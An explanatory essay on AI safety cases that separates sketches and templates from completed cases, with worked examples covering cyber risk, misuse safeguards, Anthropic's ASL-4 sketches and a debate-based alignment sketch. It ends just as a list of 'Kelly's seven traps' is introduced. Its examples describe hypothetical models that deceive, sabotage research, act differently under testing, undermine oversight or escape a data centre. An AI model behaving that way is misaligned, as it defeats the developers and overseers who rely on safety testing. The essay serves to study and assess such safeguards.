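# When sketches and templates of AI safety cases are mistaken for completed safety cases

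## What makes a safety case complete, and what are sketches and templates?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator, a board of directors or a military commander uses it to decide whether the system may go into service. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*.

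Since 2024, researchers and AI developers have tried to apply the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Many of the documents they have published are outlines. A sketch describes a possible safety case in which some details are hypothetical and some evidence does not yet exist. A template gives a reusable argument structure that a developer would have to fill in for its own system. Either can look much like a finished safety case, with the same kind of diagram and the same claim at the top, but anyone who mistook it for one would trust the model more than the evidence justifies.

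### The definition, phrase by phrase

Writers on AI often borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard that the ministry can write into its contracts with suppliers. It requires the supplier to produce "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is "safe for a given application in a given environment".

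A safety case has to specify which system it covers. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aviation, warns in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that naming the aircraft type is not enough. Some aircraft in a fleet carry extra equipment or weapons, and a crew that flies with night-vision devices may need training that other crews do not. The same difficulty arises with AI models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), one of two papers that brought the method to frontier AI, defines the system as everything a developer needs to run its models safely. Its example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for changing how the company deploys the model. A safety case for that system would provide little evidence about the safety of the same model if someone stole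 it.

The use and the environment need as much care. The Military Aviation Authority considers it unrealistic to claim that an aircraft is acceptably safe for every task in every environment. This creates a difficulty for developers of general-purpose models, who release them for many people to use as they like. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the other founding paper, answers that open-ended use can itself be the environment, as long as the developer states who has access to the model and how. Habli and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, are less satisfied with this. They describe the frontier AI work as examining a model's capabilities in isolation from any specific deployment, and they want the argument to cover the wider system in which people use the model. Under either approach, the developer has to specify a setting. An open release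 is probably the hardest setting to argue about, since nobody can examine every possible misuse individually.

The Military Aviation Authority follows Tim Kelly, whose work at York shaped much of safety case theory, in holding that an argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without an argument is unexplained. The Ministry of Defence also wants diverse evidence, so that one faulty test cannot invalidate the whole argument, and it requires engineering work that could reveal counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system does not meet its safety requirements. By Kelly's test, an outline is unfounded wherever its evidence has yet to be supplied, even if its reasoning is good.

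### Claims, evidence and doubts

Suppose a father builds a tree house. His top-level claim, or overall conclusion, is that it is safe enough for three children to play in during daylight and in light wind. Two sub-claims support this claim, that the platform will bear the children's weight and that no child will fall over the edge. His evidence for the first is that he left 240 kilograms of sandbags, twice the children's weight, on the platform overnight and nothing moved. For the second, he has measured the railing, which is a metre high.

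A neighbour raises three specific doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters. Each would undermine a different part of the safety case if it held. The first is about a piece of evidence, because the beams have stood through a wet winter since the father did the sandbag test in June. The second is about an inference from that evidence, because children jump and the test used a load that lay still. The third is about a claim, because the eldest child can easily climb a metre of railing. The father can deal with some of these doubts by inspecting the beams and testing again with a moving load. He may decide to live with others, for instance because the drop is short and the ground is soft. Buhl and colleagues write that evidence rarely proves a claim for certain; it gives a reason to believe the claim, and a defeater may override that reason.

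Suppose he had only planned the sandbag test. His argument would have the same shape, but with the words "load test" in place of the result. The planned test would be placeholder evidence, meaning evidence that is named in an argument but that nobody has collected.

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a way of diagramming a safety case that connects each claim to its evidence through a stated reason. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) similarly presents a safety case as a flow chart, with claims (called goals) in rectangles, the strategy for arguing them in parallelograms, and the evidence at the ends of the branches.

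A safety case can be incomplete even if its diagram is tidy. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) notes that the CAE and GSN notations both provide a standard way to set out incomplete arguments. The Military Aviation Authority drew its worked example in PowerPoint and left several branches undeveloped, to make the point that the quality of the thinking matters more than the notation.

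### What a finished case has and an outline lacks

An outline may have some of the following. A completed safety case has all of them.

- A specified system and setting. The developer states which version of the system the argument covers, with which safeguards, for which users and for how long. Buhl and colleagues add that it should state which later changes would call for an updated case.
- Evidence that someone has actually collected, such as test results, inspection records and expert judgements, in a form that a reviewer can check.
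- Doubts that someone has resolved or, with the authority to do so, accepted. Where evidence falls short, the Ministry of Defence requires the contractor to give reasons for operating the system anyway and ways of reducing the remaining risk. Only an "accountable person" within the responsible organisation may then judge that risk tolerable. The engineers who wrote the case may not.
- A responsible owner. Under the rules of the Military Aviation Authority, the official who runs a military aircraft programme normally owns the safety case first, and it then passes to the commander who answers for the risk to life in service.
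- A decision that the case supports, such as whether to build, buy, license or release the system.
- Upkeep after release. Aircrew logbooks, in the Military Aviation Authority's example, count as evidence of recent practice only while supervisors keep checking them. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to watch AI systems continuously and to revoke approval at once if new evidence invalidates the case.

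Completeness in this sense allows for gaps. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), part of the Ministry of Defence's online guidance for equipment projects, accepts that a project may have to pass a milestone with some safety information missing. The official in charge must then consider how users will learn of the resulting limits, how to enforce them, and whether several limits might interact to make things worse. Such a gap differs from a gap in a sketch because someone with authority has examined it and accepted the risk.

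The six elements distinguish a complete safety case from an incomplete one, but a complete case can still be wrong. Buhl and colleagues report the long-standing criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

The Military Aviation Authority distinguishes the safety case, which is the argument with all its supporting material, from the safety case report, which summarises it at a particular moment. An AI developer might publish only a summary and keep the test details confidential. Outsiders reading a public document with little detail therefore cannot tell whether there is a finished case behind it or nothing at all, unless the developer explains what exists.

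### Five kinds of document

Writers on AI use the term "safety case" loosely. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, describe part of their paper as "an example of a full safety case", where they work through what one might look like. It helps to distinguish five kinds of document. The labels "research safety case" and "decision safety case" are chosen for convenience.

| Kind | What it contains | What it can show about a particular model |
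|---|---|---|
| Methods paper | A general account of how to build or judge safety cases | Nothing directly; it helps a developer work out which arguments and evidence to look for |
| Template | A reusable argument structure with blanks for the system, the tests and the results | Nothing until a developer fills it in |
| Sketch | An outline of a possible safety case, with some hypothetical details and some placeholder evidence | What would have to be true for such a model to be safe enough |
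| Research safety case | An argument about a real model, with real test results, that its authors publish as research and that no one has shown to have governed a decision | How the model did in those tests, and how far the results support the claim under the stated assumptions |
| Decision safety case | A safety case on which a named organisation relied when it decided to train, use or release a system | Why that organisation judged the model safe enough, for which use and on what evidence |

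In their methods paper, Clymer and colleagues ask a developer to define the system and the decision at stake, turn "no catastrophe" into a list of specific unacceptable outcomes, and justify its assumptions about the setting. The developer then breaks the system into smaller parts and argues that no part is likely to cause one of those outcomes on its own, and finally that the parts are unlikely to cause one together. The probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period has to fall below a threshold, such as 0.1%.

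Developers can make four kinds of argument that a model is safe. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. A control argument relies on restrictions around the model, such as monitoring. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm but claims that it will behave as intended. A deference argument relies on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned credibility as advisers.

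Even an inability argument, the most practical of these in 2024, takes several steps. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, lists ways to cause the harm and designs safe stand-in tasks. The model must fail those tasks even after the developer has fine-tuned it (trained it further) to succeed at them. The developer must also show that the fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will not acquire the ability while in use, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as real attackers would be. The paper describes these steps, but whoever builds the case must supply evidence for each one about a specific model. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and scalability to more powerful systems, and none received the top rating on all three.

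In its 2024 research plans, AISI observed that a template applies more widely than a sketch, while a sketch goes into details that its writers may largely have to guess. Even guessed details are useful, because critics can find holes more easily in a detailed argument than in a general one. AISI also wrote that nobody could yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of 2024, and it offered sketches that might later serve as building blocks. The Military Aviation Authority declines to issue any template for aircraft that people could fill in "with minimal critical analysis". The same caution applies to AI, because a developer that has filled in every blank still has to show that the structure suits its own system.

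The sketch in Buhl and colleagues' paper shows how specific a sketch can look. Its imaginary model has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and is available to anyone with a free online account. The risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. The evidence section lists an evaluation report, a report from outside red-teamers and a forecast of how far the model might improve after release, but it only describes these documents, and a developer would have to produce them. Buhl and colleagues say they do not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

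A research safety case and a decision safety case can be hard to tell apart from outside, because both concern a real model and contain real results. They differ in what people did with them. Buhl and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which the developer produces the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and the people with the power to say no receive it before they decide. A research safety case may be the better argued of the two, but it leaves open whether customers received the version and safeguards that the researchers tested.

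Any of the five may also be independently reviewed. In British defence projects, the Ministry of Defence may appoint an independent safety auditor. The contractor does not choose the auditor but must give them reasonable access to its safety records. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, which evaluators would weigh against the safety case as in a trial. How much a review establishes depends on the material the reviewers have. Experts who examine a sketch, as AISI planned to do informally, may find the reasoning sound without learning anything about an actual model. Reviewers of a research or decision safety case can also rerun some of the tests.

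### What still had to happen

Buhl and colleagues favoured safety cases for frontier AI and thought developers could already write rudimentary ones. They also set out the problems that had to be addressed before safety cases could "substantially inform decisions". They warned that if developers and governments did not address them, using safety cases might be inadvisable, because the conclusions could be unreliable and biased and people could rely on them too much.

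The first problem was that there was no established method for writing a safety case for frontier AI, experts disagreed about how much assurance the available tests gave, and nobody had settled how strict the standard should be. The advice was for developers to start writing safety cases at once, since the method would improve with practice, but that decision-makers "should not rely on safety cases until methodologies are more robust".

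The second was the lack of dependable safeguards. Buhl and colleagues thought that developers could make reasonable inability arguments for the models of 2024, but expected those arguments to fail as capabilities grew. Nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of models with seriously dangerous capabilities, and users could easily get round safeguards such as a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. Buhl and colleagues thought decision-makers could still use safety cases without waiting for better safeguards, because the lack of an adequate case was a reason to withhold such a model.

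The remaining problems concerned institutions. Inside a company, different people should write, review and stress-test the case. A regulator would need a body that could receive confidential material securely and had enough staff, expertise and access to the models to examine it properly. Buhl and colleagues suggested provisional bodies that would advise at first and gain decision-making powers later. They also wanted third parties involved, but they regarded that as a goal for a mature system and saw no need to delay safety cases until it was met.

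They also urged developers to commit to releasing no future generation of models until a safety case had passed internal review. This is compatible with the advice not to rely on early safety cases if an early case can stop a release but cannot justify one. A developer that fails to build a convincing argument has learned something important about its model, even while the method is too immature for a successful argument to establish that the model is safe.

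## What do the published sketches and templates say they show?

Four outlines from 2024 and 2025 cover several arguments a frontier AI developer might want to make: that a model is too weak to be dangerous, that safeguards keep people from misusing it, or that it will not work against the company that built it. All four are about imaginary systems. Their authors say so, some more prominently than others, and are mostly frank about the evidence they lack.

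### From a claim about cyber risk down to a test score

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how a developer could argue that a model is too poor at hacking to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They draw the argument as a CAE tree that ends in test results. They worked at AISI and at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

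The template by Goemans and colleagues argues only that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. A full safety case would claim that the system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind, and would then divide that risk into domains such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Goemans and colleagues mark both steps as out of scope. For the second step, a developer would have to show that the list of domains is complete and that risks that are acceptable individually are also acceptable together. The template has no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because Goemans and colleagues thought nobody could yet evaluate one reliably.

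The cyber branch then splits into conventional attacks, which use techniques experts already understand, and novel ones. Because a developer may be unable to test for an attack nobody has imagined, the argument for novel attacks relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters to this argument. Harm could spread faster than monitoring can catch it, and a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw its own product. They leave the answers to whoever writes a comprehensive safety case.

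For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. The template works through one in which a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks available, uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest attacks because an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

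Nobody can test this claim on a real power station, so the developer needs safe substitutes, called proxy tasks. The template uses Capture-The-Flag challenges, in which the participant must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. One set tests whether the model can discover weaknesses, and another tests whether it can exploit them.

The last step is to run the tests. The template contains no scores, so suppose, for illustration, that apprentices using only internet search solve 18 of 40 discovery challenges and that the model solves 11 with some help from an evaluator. This result would support one of the most specific claims in the tree, that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline. To conclude from this that there is "no unacceptable cyber risk", the developer must also show that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability, that the challenges predict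 success against real targets, and that the apprentices' score is a fair baseline. It must then make a similar argument for other ways of running the test and for every other risk model on its list.

### Which boxes hold evidence

| Part of the argument | What the template contains | What a developer would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| System and setting | A "hypothetical AI system" with no specified deployment | The model, who can use it, and whether the release is staged, global or open |
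| Novel attacks | The names of three kinds of evidence | Working monitoring, both written procedures and answers to the two defeaters |
| Risk models | One worked example and a few illustrations, drawn from published research and advice from AISI | A full risk analysis, outside validation and an argument for each risk model |
| Proxy tasks and baselines | The type of challenge, with a suggestion to draw on an existing benchmark | The chosen tasks, experiments with people at each skill level, and expert judgement on how well the tasks predict real ability |
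| Test results | A claim for the results to support | Scores from each kind of test, and an independent review |
| Full use of the model's ability | Methods for bringing that ability out and kinds of evidence that evaluators used them | Records and transcripts of the attempts, with a review |
| Completeness of the lists | Some claims with nothing beneath them | Reasons to think that the lists leave nothing important out |

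The only real evidence in the template is about attackers, and most of the other evidence boxes hold only placeholders. Goemans and colleagues took their risk modelling mainly from a published study of how to protect AI models from theft, supplemented by AISI's advice. That material helps a developer decide what to test, but it doesn't show how a particular model would perform.

Three claims have no evidence box. The first is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack, which is true by definition. The second is that proxy tasks are adequate as long as the tasks and their thresholds are. The third is that evaluators can underestimate a model only if they don't try hard enough or the model deliberately underperforms. The second and third could be false, and Goemans and colleagues say they leave both as assumptions "unsupported by evidence".

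Baselines may be the hardest part of the template to fill in. A developer needs to know how well people at each skill level perform with and without the model, but volunteers in a study may be less determined than attackers. Goemans and colleagues write that an inability argument is less credible without reliable data of this kind. They also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure could choose tasks that the model happens to do badly on. External validation of the tasks would help guard against this.

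Even a completed template would probably sound more certain than it should, because its claims are either true or false, with no indication of how confident the developer is in each. If an argument needs ten independent claims to hold and each is 95% likely, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions attach probabilities to the claims and use them to calculate the probability of the top-level claim.

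### When the model could help someone do harm

A developer can make an inability argument only if its model does badly on the tests. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) consider an AI assistant that could give real help to someone planning large-scale harm, so the developer in their example has to argue that its safeguards make this help too laborious to obtain.

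The argument begins with a red team. The developer pays its members to get the safeguarded assistant to answer a representative set of harmful requests, and it records how long this takes them. It then puts those times into an "uplift model", which estimates how much extra harm the assistant would cause in a year. For any scenario, the model calculates risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from each success, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after a novice has spent time t on it, and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

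Safeguards lower the risk by delaying success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt needs 100 answers and a novice can use ten a day, so the work takes ten days. If the safeguards add forty days of effort, the novice doesn't reach the same chance of success until day fifty, and many people would have given up by then. The developer also promises to keep testing after release and to correct any dangerous deployment within a month.

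Much of this is still blank. The class of risk, the route to harm and the acceptable level of risk appear as the letters X, Y and T. In a footnote, Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline "an arbitrary stand-in". They defend it with a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly fail and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, but the simulation uses example values. They also say that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, although a developer could make them all conservative.

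The claim tree near the end of the paper is worded differently. Clymer and colleagues introduce it with the words "Using all the evidence gathered above", and many of its evidence entries are in the present tense. For example, the developer hires contractors for their technical credentials and pays them large sums when they succeed, but this developer is fictional. Four entries consist only of the words "Expert assessment". The conclusion depends on the claim that the risk forecast for the coming month is below the threshold, but the paper has no forecast for a real model. A few entries cite published research, such as work on whether language models can fake good behaviour well enough to survive safety testing. This is real evidence, but it isn't about the assistant in the example.

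### When the model itself might be the problem

Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) addresses models that might work against the people testing them. ASL-4 is an AI Safety Level, undefined at the time, in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets stricter precautions for more capable models. In the sketches, a hypothetical developer cannot rule out that its model could cause a catastrophe, sabotage its work, behave differently when tested or undermine oversight. The developer therefore cannot fully trust ordinary safety tests, because the model might interfere with them.

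One sketch relies on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers identify patterns of internal activity, called features, that accompany deception or an intention to carry out a harmful plan. The developer watches for these features while people use the model, and ends the session if a serious one appears. The researchers test this method on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. They also hold a contest in which one team builds such a model and another tries to catch it, and in the sketch the second team succeeds every time.

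None of these experiments took place. Before the argument starts, Anthropic asks the reader to assume that all the evidence is hypothetical and reflects "an optimistic view of how experiments will turn out". A long list of limitations follows the argument. A feature for harmful intent might also activate when the model is writing about Voldemort. Features might change their meaning over a long conversation, researchers might miss some of them, and models deliberately trained to misbehave might not resemble one that goes wrong by accident. It is also unclear what would count as winning the contest. Anthropic does not know whether it should be enough for the second team to lose once, improve its methods and then win every later round.

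Another sketch, about incentives, has a narrower aim. Its developer wants to show that one common form of training, which rewards a model for answers people would prefer, does not make the model deceptive. The developer gives the model a private scratchpad hidden from the scoring system, adjusts the model so that it starts out deceiving between 10% and 90% of the time, and then checks whether deceptive answers earn higher rewards. In the sketch, they earn lower rewards on average, and deception becomes rarer as training goes on.

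This result is also imaginary. Even if it were real, the developer would need separate evidence that the model was not deceptive before this stage of training. It would also have to assume that reasoning on the scratchpad reveals what the training rewards, and that good behaviour in training carries over to actual use. Anthropic finds these assumptions plausible but not "watertight". A model that deceived 1% of the time before the training might still do so afterwards. Anthropic therefore regards the sketch as one component of a larger safety case. The remaining sketch is about AI control.

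Checking is even harder when the model knows more than its supervisors. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at AISI (2025) imagine a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The main worry is that the agent could sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

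The developer trains the agent through debate. One AI system argues for an answer, another looks for flaws, and a simulation of a human judge decides who wins. If honesty is the best strategy in this game, then training the systems to win should also make them honest. The argument has four steps:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
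3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot do unacceptable damage.

If the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and ε is 0.1%, it would make at most ten errors on average. The fourth step would then hold only if sabotage takes far more than ten bad actions. The sketch has no real values for any of these quantities.

The first step has the largest gap. During training, a model might avoid some strategies that would earn a high reward, and then it would never learn to play well. The developer needs evidence that this has not happened, and Buhl and colleagues write that they do not know how to get it reliably. They deliberately leave the evidence boxes blank for two claims. The first, which they call "mostly a hunch", is that this avoidance is the main obstacle to good play. The second is that small errors in the debaters'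 probabilities will not change the outcome of a debate.

Some research supports the sketch. Mathematicians have shown that players can find the best strategies within a reasonable time in a simpler kind of game, but the debate game is not of that kind. In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when the debaters had little or no such advantage. The sketch works through only research sabotage, leaving malicious code and the agent's escape from the data centre to other arguments. It also applies only where a few mistakes cannot cause great harm, which Buhl and colleagues think probably excludes the most dangerous superhuman systems.

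### Newer documents from 2026

More recent publications tend to be about method. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a January 2026 paper, treats a template as a "reusable structured blueprint" and cites the cyber template as an example. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered "initial guidelines" for safety cases that would support a decision to continue training a model. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star", which suggests that it does not think its current documentation meets that standard.

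Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worked through a fuller example. Their fictional company, RobotCorp, builds robots that work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write some of its product code. They examine the risk that the agent covertly pursues its own aims. The example builds on Google DeepMind's published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's test results are about an actual model, but RobotCorp's robots, staff and working conditions are invented, so those results cannot show that the coding agent would be safe at RobotCorp.

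Barrett and colleagues devised tests of whether a decision-maker can show that they understand a safety case well enough to take responsibility for relying on it. The decision-maker would have to explain the argument, make predictions from it and challenge it. The researchers had not yet tried the tests on anyone. They warn that, as release schedules tighten and AI systems write more of the documents, the existence of a safety case may no longer show that anyone understands the system well enough.

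### Where the disclaimers stand

The published sketches and templates mostly make modest claims. Goemans and colleagues want to illustrate that a cyber safety case "could be viable in principle". Anthropic hopes to learn which research matters, reasoning that a problem that is hard to solve within a sketch will probably be hard under any strategy. Buhl and colleagues use the debate sketch to find the most important missing evidence. The misuse paper makes a stronger claim, as its authors believe developers could put their evaluation method into practice.

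The table lists the decision each argument would support if someone completed it. None of the documents records an organisation making that decision based on the argument.

| Document | System | Evidence | Main disclaimer and its place | Decision it would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber template (2024) | Hypothetical model | Published research on attackers; no test scores | "Proof of concept" in the abstract; "does not guarantee safety" in the introduction | Whether to deploy a model |
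| Anthropic's interpretability sketch (2024) | Hypothetical ASL-4 model | Imagined experiments that turn out well | None of the sketches "fully succeeds", in the opening section; a further warning at the head of the sketch | Whether to deploy such a model |
| Anthropic's incentives sketch (2024) | Hypothetical model that monitors or evaluates other AI systems | One imagined experiment | As above, with a reminder at the head of the sketch | Whether to trust the model in that role |
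| Debate sketch (2025) | Hypothetical research agent | Some theory and earlier experiments; two boxes deliberately blank | Unsolved problems in the abstract; "hypothetical" details in the introduction; "not strong with current techniques" in the conclusion | Whether to use the agent inside the company |
| Misuse example (2025) | Hypothetical AI assistant | Assumed procedures, stand-in figures and some published research | "Hypothetical developer" in the abstract; "toy model" in the discussion | Whether to release the assistant and keep it available |
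| RobotCorp example (2026) | Coding agent at a fictional company | Google DeepMind's published case, applied to an invented setting | "Provisional methodology" in the abstract; "fictional company" in the introduction | Whether to let the agent write product code |

The debate sketch is the hardest to misread. Its title contains the word "sketch", and its abstract says that the argument could become compelling if researchers solved a list of open problems. The title of Anthropic's post also contains the word, and its opening section says that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages and that nothing in the post is a commitment or a plan. The post also uses separate formatting for text written in the voice of an imaginary developer.

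The cyber template has "template" in its title, and its abstract describes how developers "could argue" their case, but neither states outright that the paper contains no test results. An appendix formally defines the AI system as hypothetical, although anyone who reads the main text will see that the scores are missing.

The misuse paper is the easiest of the four earlier outlines to mistake for a finished case. Its title includes the words "An Example Safety Case", and its abstract ends by describing the work as a concrete path to "rigorously justifying" that the risk of misuse is low. The abstract does mention a hypothetical developer, and in the body of the paper the authors call their work a sketch. Their strongest warning, that the uplift model is "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", appears only in the discussion, after the complete claim tree.

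## How can a conditional argument be read as a finding of safety?

The argument in a sketch is that a system is safe enough if certain premises hold. A reader who overlooks the "if" can take this as a finding that the system is safe. The father who had only planned his sandbag test could truthfully tell his neighbour that the tree house will bear the children if the platform holds 240 kilograms overnight. This gives the neighbour good reason to ask for the test, but not yet to let a child climb up.

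Some sketches rest on premises that are hard to meet, such as the investigators' perfect record in Anthropic's interpretability sketch. A reader can find the reasoning from that premise persuasive without knowing whether real investigators would do as well.

### What dropping the "if" does to the numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is 95% likely to be safe enough if all the premises of a sketch hold, and that there is a 40% chance that they all hold. Each premise could still be plausible on its own, since eighteen independent premises that are each 95% likely have about a 40% chance of all holding.

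The overall probability also depends on q, the chance that the model is safe enough when at least one premise fails:

P(safe enough) = (0.40 × 0.95) + (0.60 × q) = 0.38 + 0.60q

The overall probability is 38% if the model is certain to be unsafe whenever a premise fails (q = 0), 68% if q = 0.5, and 98% if the model is certain to be safe even when a premise fails (q = 1).

A reader who drops the "if" would put the probability at 95%. This is correct only if q is also 95%, meaning the model is just as likely to be safe when the premises fail as when they hold. In that case, an argument built on the premises gives no reason to trust the model.

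A sketch supplies at most the 95%, and the published sketches don't supply even that for a real model. The 40% has to come from evidence about the model in question. If a developer runs the tests and the results raise the 40% to 90%, the overall probability lies between 85.5% and 95.5%. The width of this range always equals the probability that a premise fails, so evidence that makes the premises more likely narrows it even if nobody can estimate q.

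The size of q probably depends on the kind of argument. If the evaluators of a weak model fail to bring out its full ability, the model may still be too weak to do harm, so q could be high. In the misuse example by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, if the safeguards delay attackers less than the red team's results suggest, little else may prevent harm, so q would probably be lower.

Even a finished safety case keeps some conditions, because its evidence makes the conclusion probable rather than certain, as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) explains. The notations for these arguments draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work in the 1950s. In his best-known example, a man born in Bermuda is presumably a British subject, unless both his parents were foreigners. Toulmin gave "presumably" and "unless" their own places in the structure of an argument, but the top-level claim of a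 safety case often includes neither word.

### Where the condition gets lost

Safety engineers usually phrase the claims in a diagram as plain statements, which gives reviewers something definite to accept or reject. They may do this even when the argument is at an early stage. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examines a preliminary study of whether a safety case was possible for the whole airspace of the member countries of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Both arguments proposed in the study had the top-level claim "the airspace is safe", but neither covered the handover of aircraft between controllers in neighbouring regions. Unfinished arguments can therefore have unconditional top-level claims, although Greenwell and colleagues did not investigate whether anyone took this one at face value.

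Tim Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid recommended that writers make the more careful argument that "the risks are controlled", because no system is absolutely safe and most go into service with limitations. Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, endorses this advice in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He also warns that a GSN diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its writers start from the goal of showing that the system is safe.

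An unqualified claim can hide doubts about its evidence, even when that evidence exists. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), Chris Hobbs, an engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, imagines a claim that a project's programmers are competent, supported by records showing that they all completed a training course. The records are accurate, but the teacher was giving the course for the first time, it focused on C rather than C++, and it was two years earlier. Hobbs complains that GSN has limited means of expressing such doubts.

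Readers can also lose sight of a condition that the writer has put somewhere else. GSN's "context" element links a short phrase in the argument to details in another place. For example, the top-level claim might be that an AI assistant is acceptably safe "in its intended use", while a linked document restricts that use to vetted customers. Graydon, in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance*, found that the definitions of this element allow several interpretations. He warned that confidence in a system's safety might be misplaced if readers don't share an understanding of how the context affects the main claim, though he did not claim to have measured this effect.

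People may also mistake a promise to use a method for a result of using it. Greenwell and colleagues found a version of this in another Eurocontrol safety case, written before a plan to fly aircraft closer together vertically took effect. One claim in it was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one of the four supporting statements was relevant to validity. The others were about aspects of the training programme that had been specified, which doesn't show that the training works.

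The same mistake could happen in public discussion of AI. A developer might commit to writing a safety case before each major release, and people might assume that every model on sale has passed one. Keeping the commitment would show only that the developer wrote a document before each major release. If the tests went badly and the developer was honest, that document might conclude that the model was not safe enough.

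Some people may also mistake a conditional argument for a finding of safety because they read only the title or summary, which has little room for conditions. The title of the misuse paper, for instance, includes none of the paper's warnings. Diagrams can mislead in a similar way. *SmartGSN* (2024) notes that the notation lets a writer attach an "undeveloped" mark to any part of an argument that still needs work. The mark is a small diamond, which someone copying the diagram onto a slide could easily leave out.

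A chain of citations could gradually remove the condition. Suppose a sketch contains the sentence "If the red team's results carry over to real attackers, the risk stays below the threshold." A review article lists the sketch as "a safety case for misuse safeguards", without saying that it is a sketch. A policy brief then cites the review as evidence that safety cases have found misuse safeguards to be effective. Each writer has changed only a few words, and the last may not have read the sketch. Citations can also preserve a document's status, as they do where *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* cites the cyber template.

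The reputation of aviation and nuclear engineering could also make an outline seem more solid than it is. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case in safety-critical industries comes with an assessment of how much confidence the argument deserves and a process that continues throughout the system's life. Someone who knows that nuclear plants need safety cases may assume that an AI document with the same name comes with both. Greenwell and colleagues list the "association fallacy" and the appeal to improper authority among 33 fallacies to look for in safety arguments, but they did not study people's reactions to AI documents.

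The reputation that AI safety cases borrow from older industries may be partly undeserved even there. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, the York engineers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) had already pointed out the shortage of evidence that safety cases work, which Buhl and colleagues concede. They stressed that this doesn't prove safety cases don't work, since most safety activities are equally hard to evaluate. A sceptic could accept that and still ask why a comparison with the nuclear industry should make an AI safety case sketch more convincing.

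Finally, a reader may apply an argument about a hypothetical AI model to a real one. Greenwell and colleagues call a closely related mistake "oversimplification": citing evidence from a model of a system's behavior without showing that the model corresponds to the system. For example, a reader might conclude that a company's chatbot is low risk because it has the same kinds of safeguards as the imaginary assistant in the misuse example. That conclusion could be wrong because the chatbot might be much easier to trick, or because far more people might try. This mistake is probably more tempting when a sketch closely resembles a product that people already use, although that is also a guess.

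### Kelly's seven traps

Tim Kelly wrote about related problems in a 2008 article, *Are Safety Cases Working?*, which Haddon-Cave recommends and summarises. Kelly identified seven traps:
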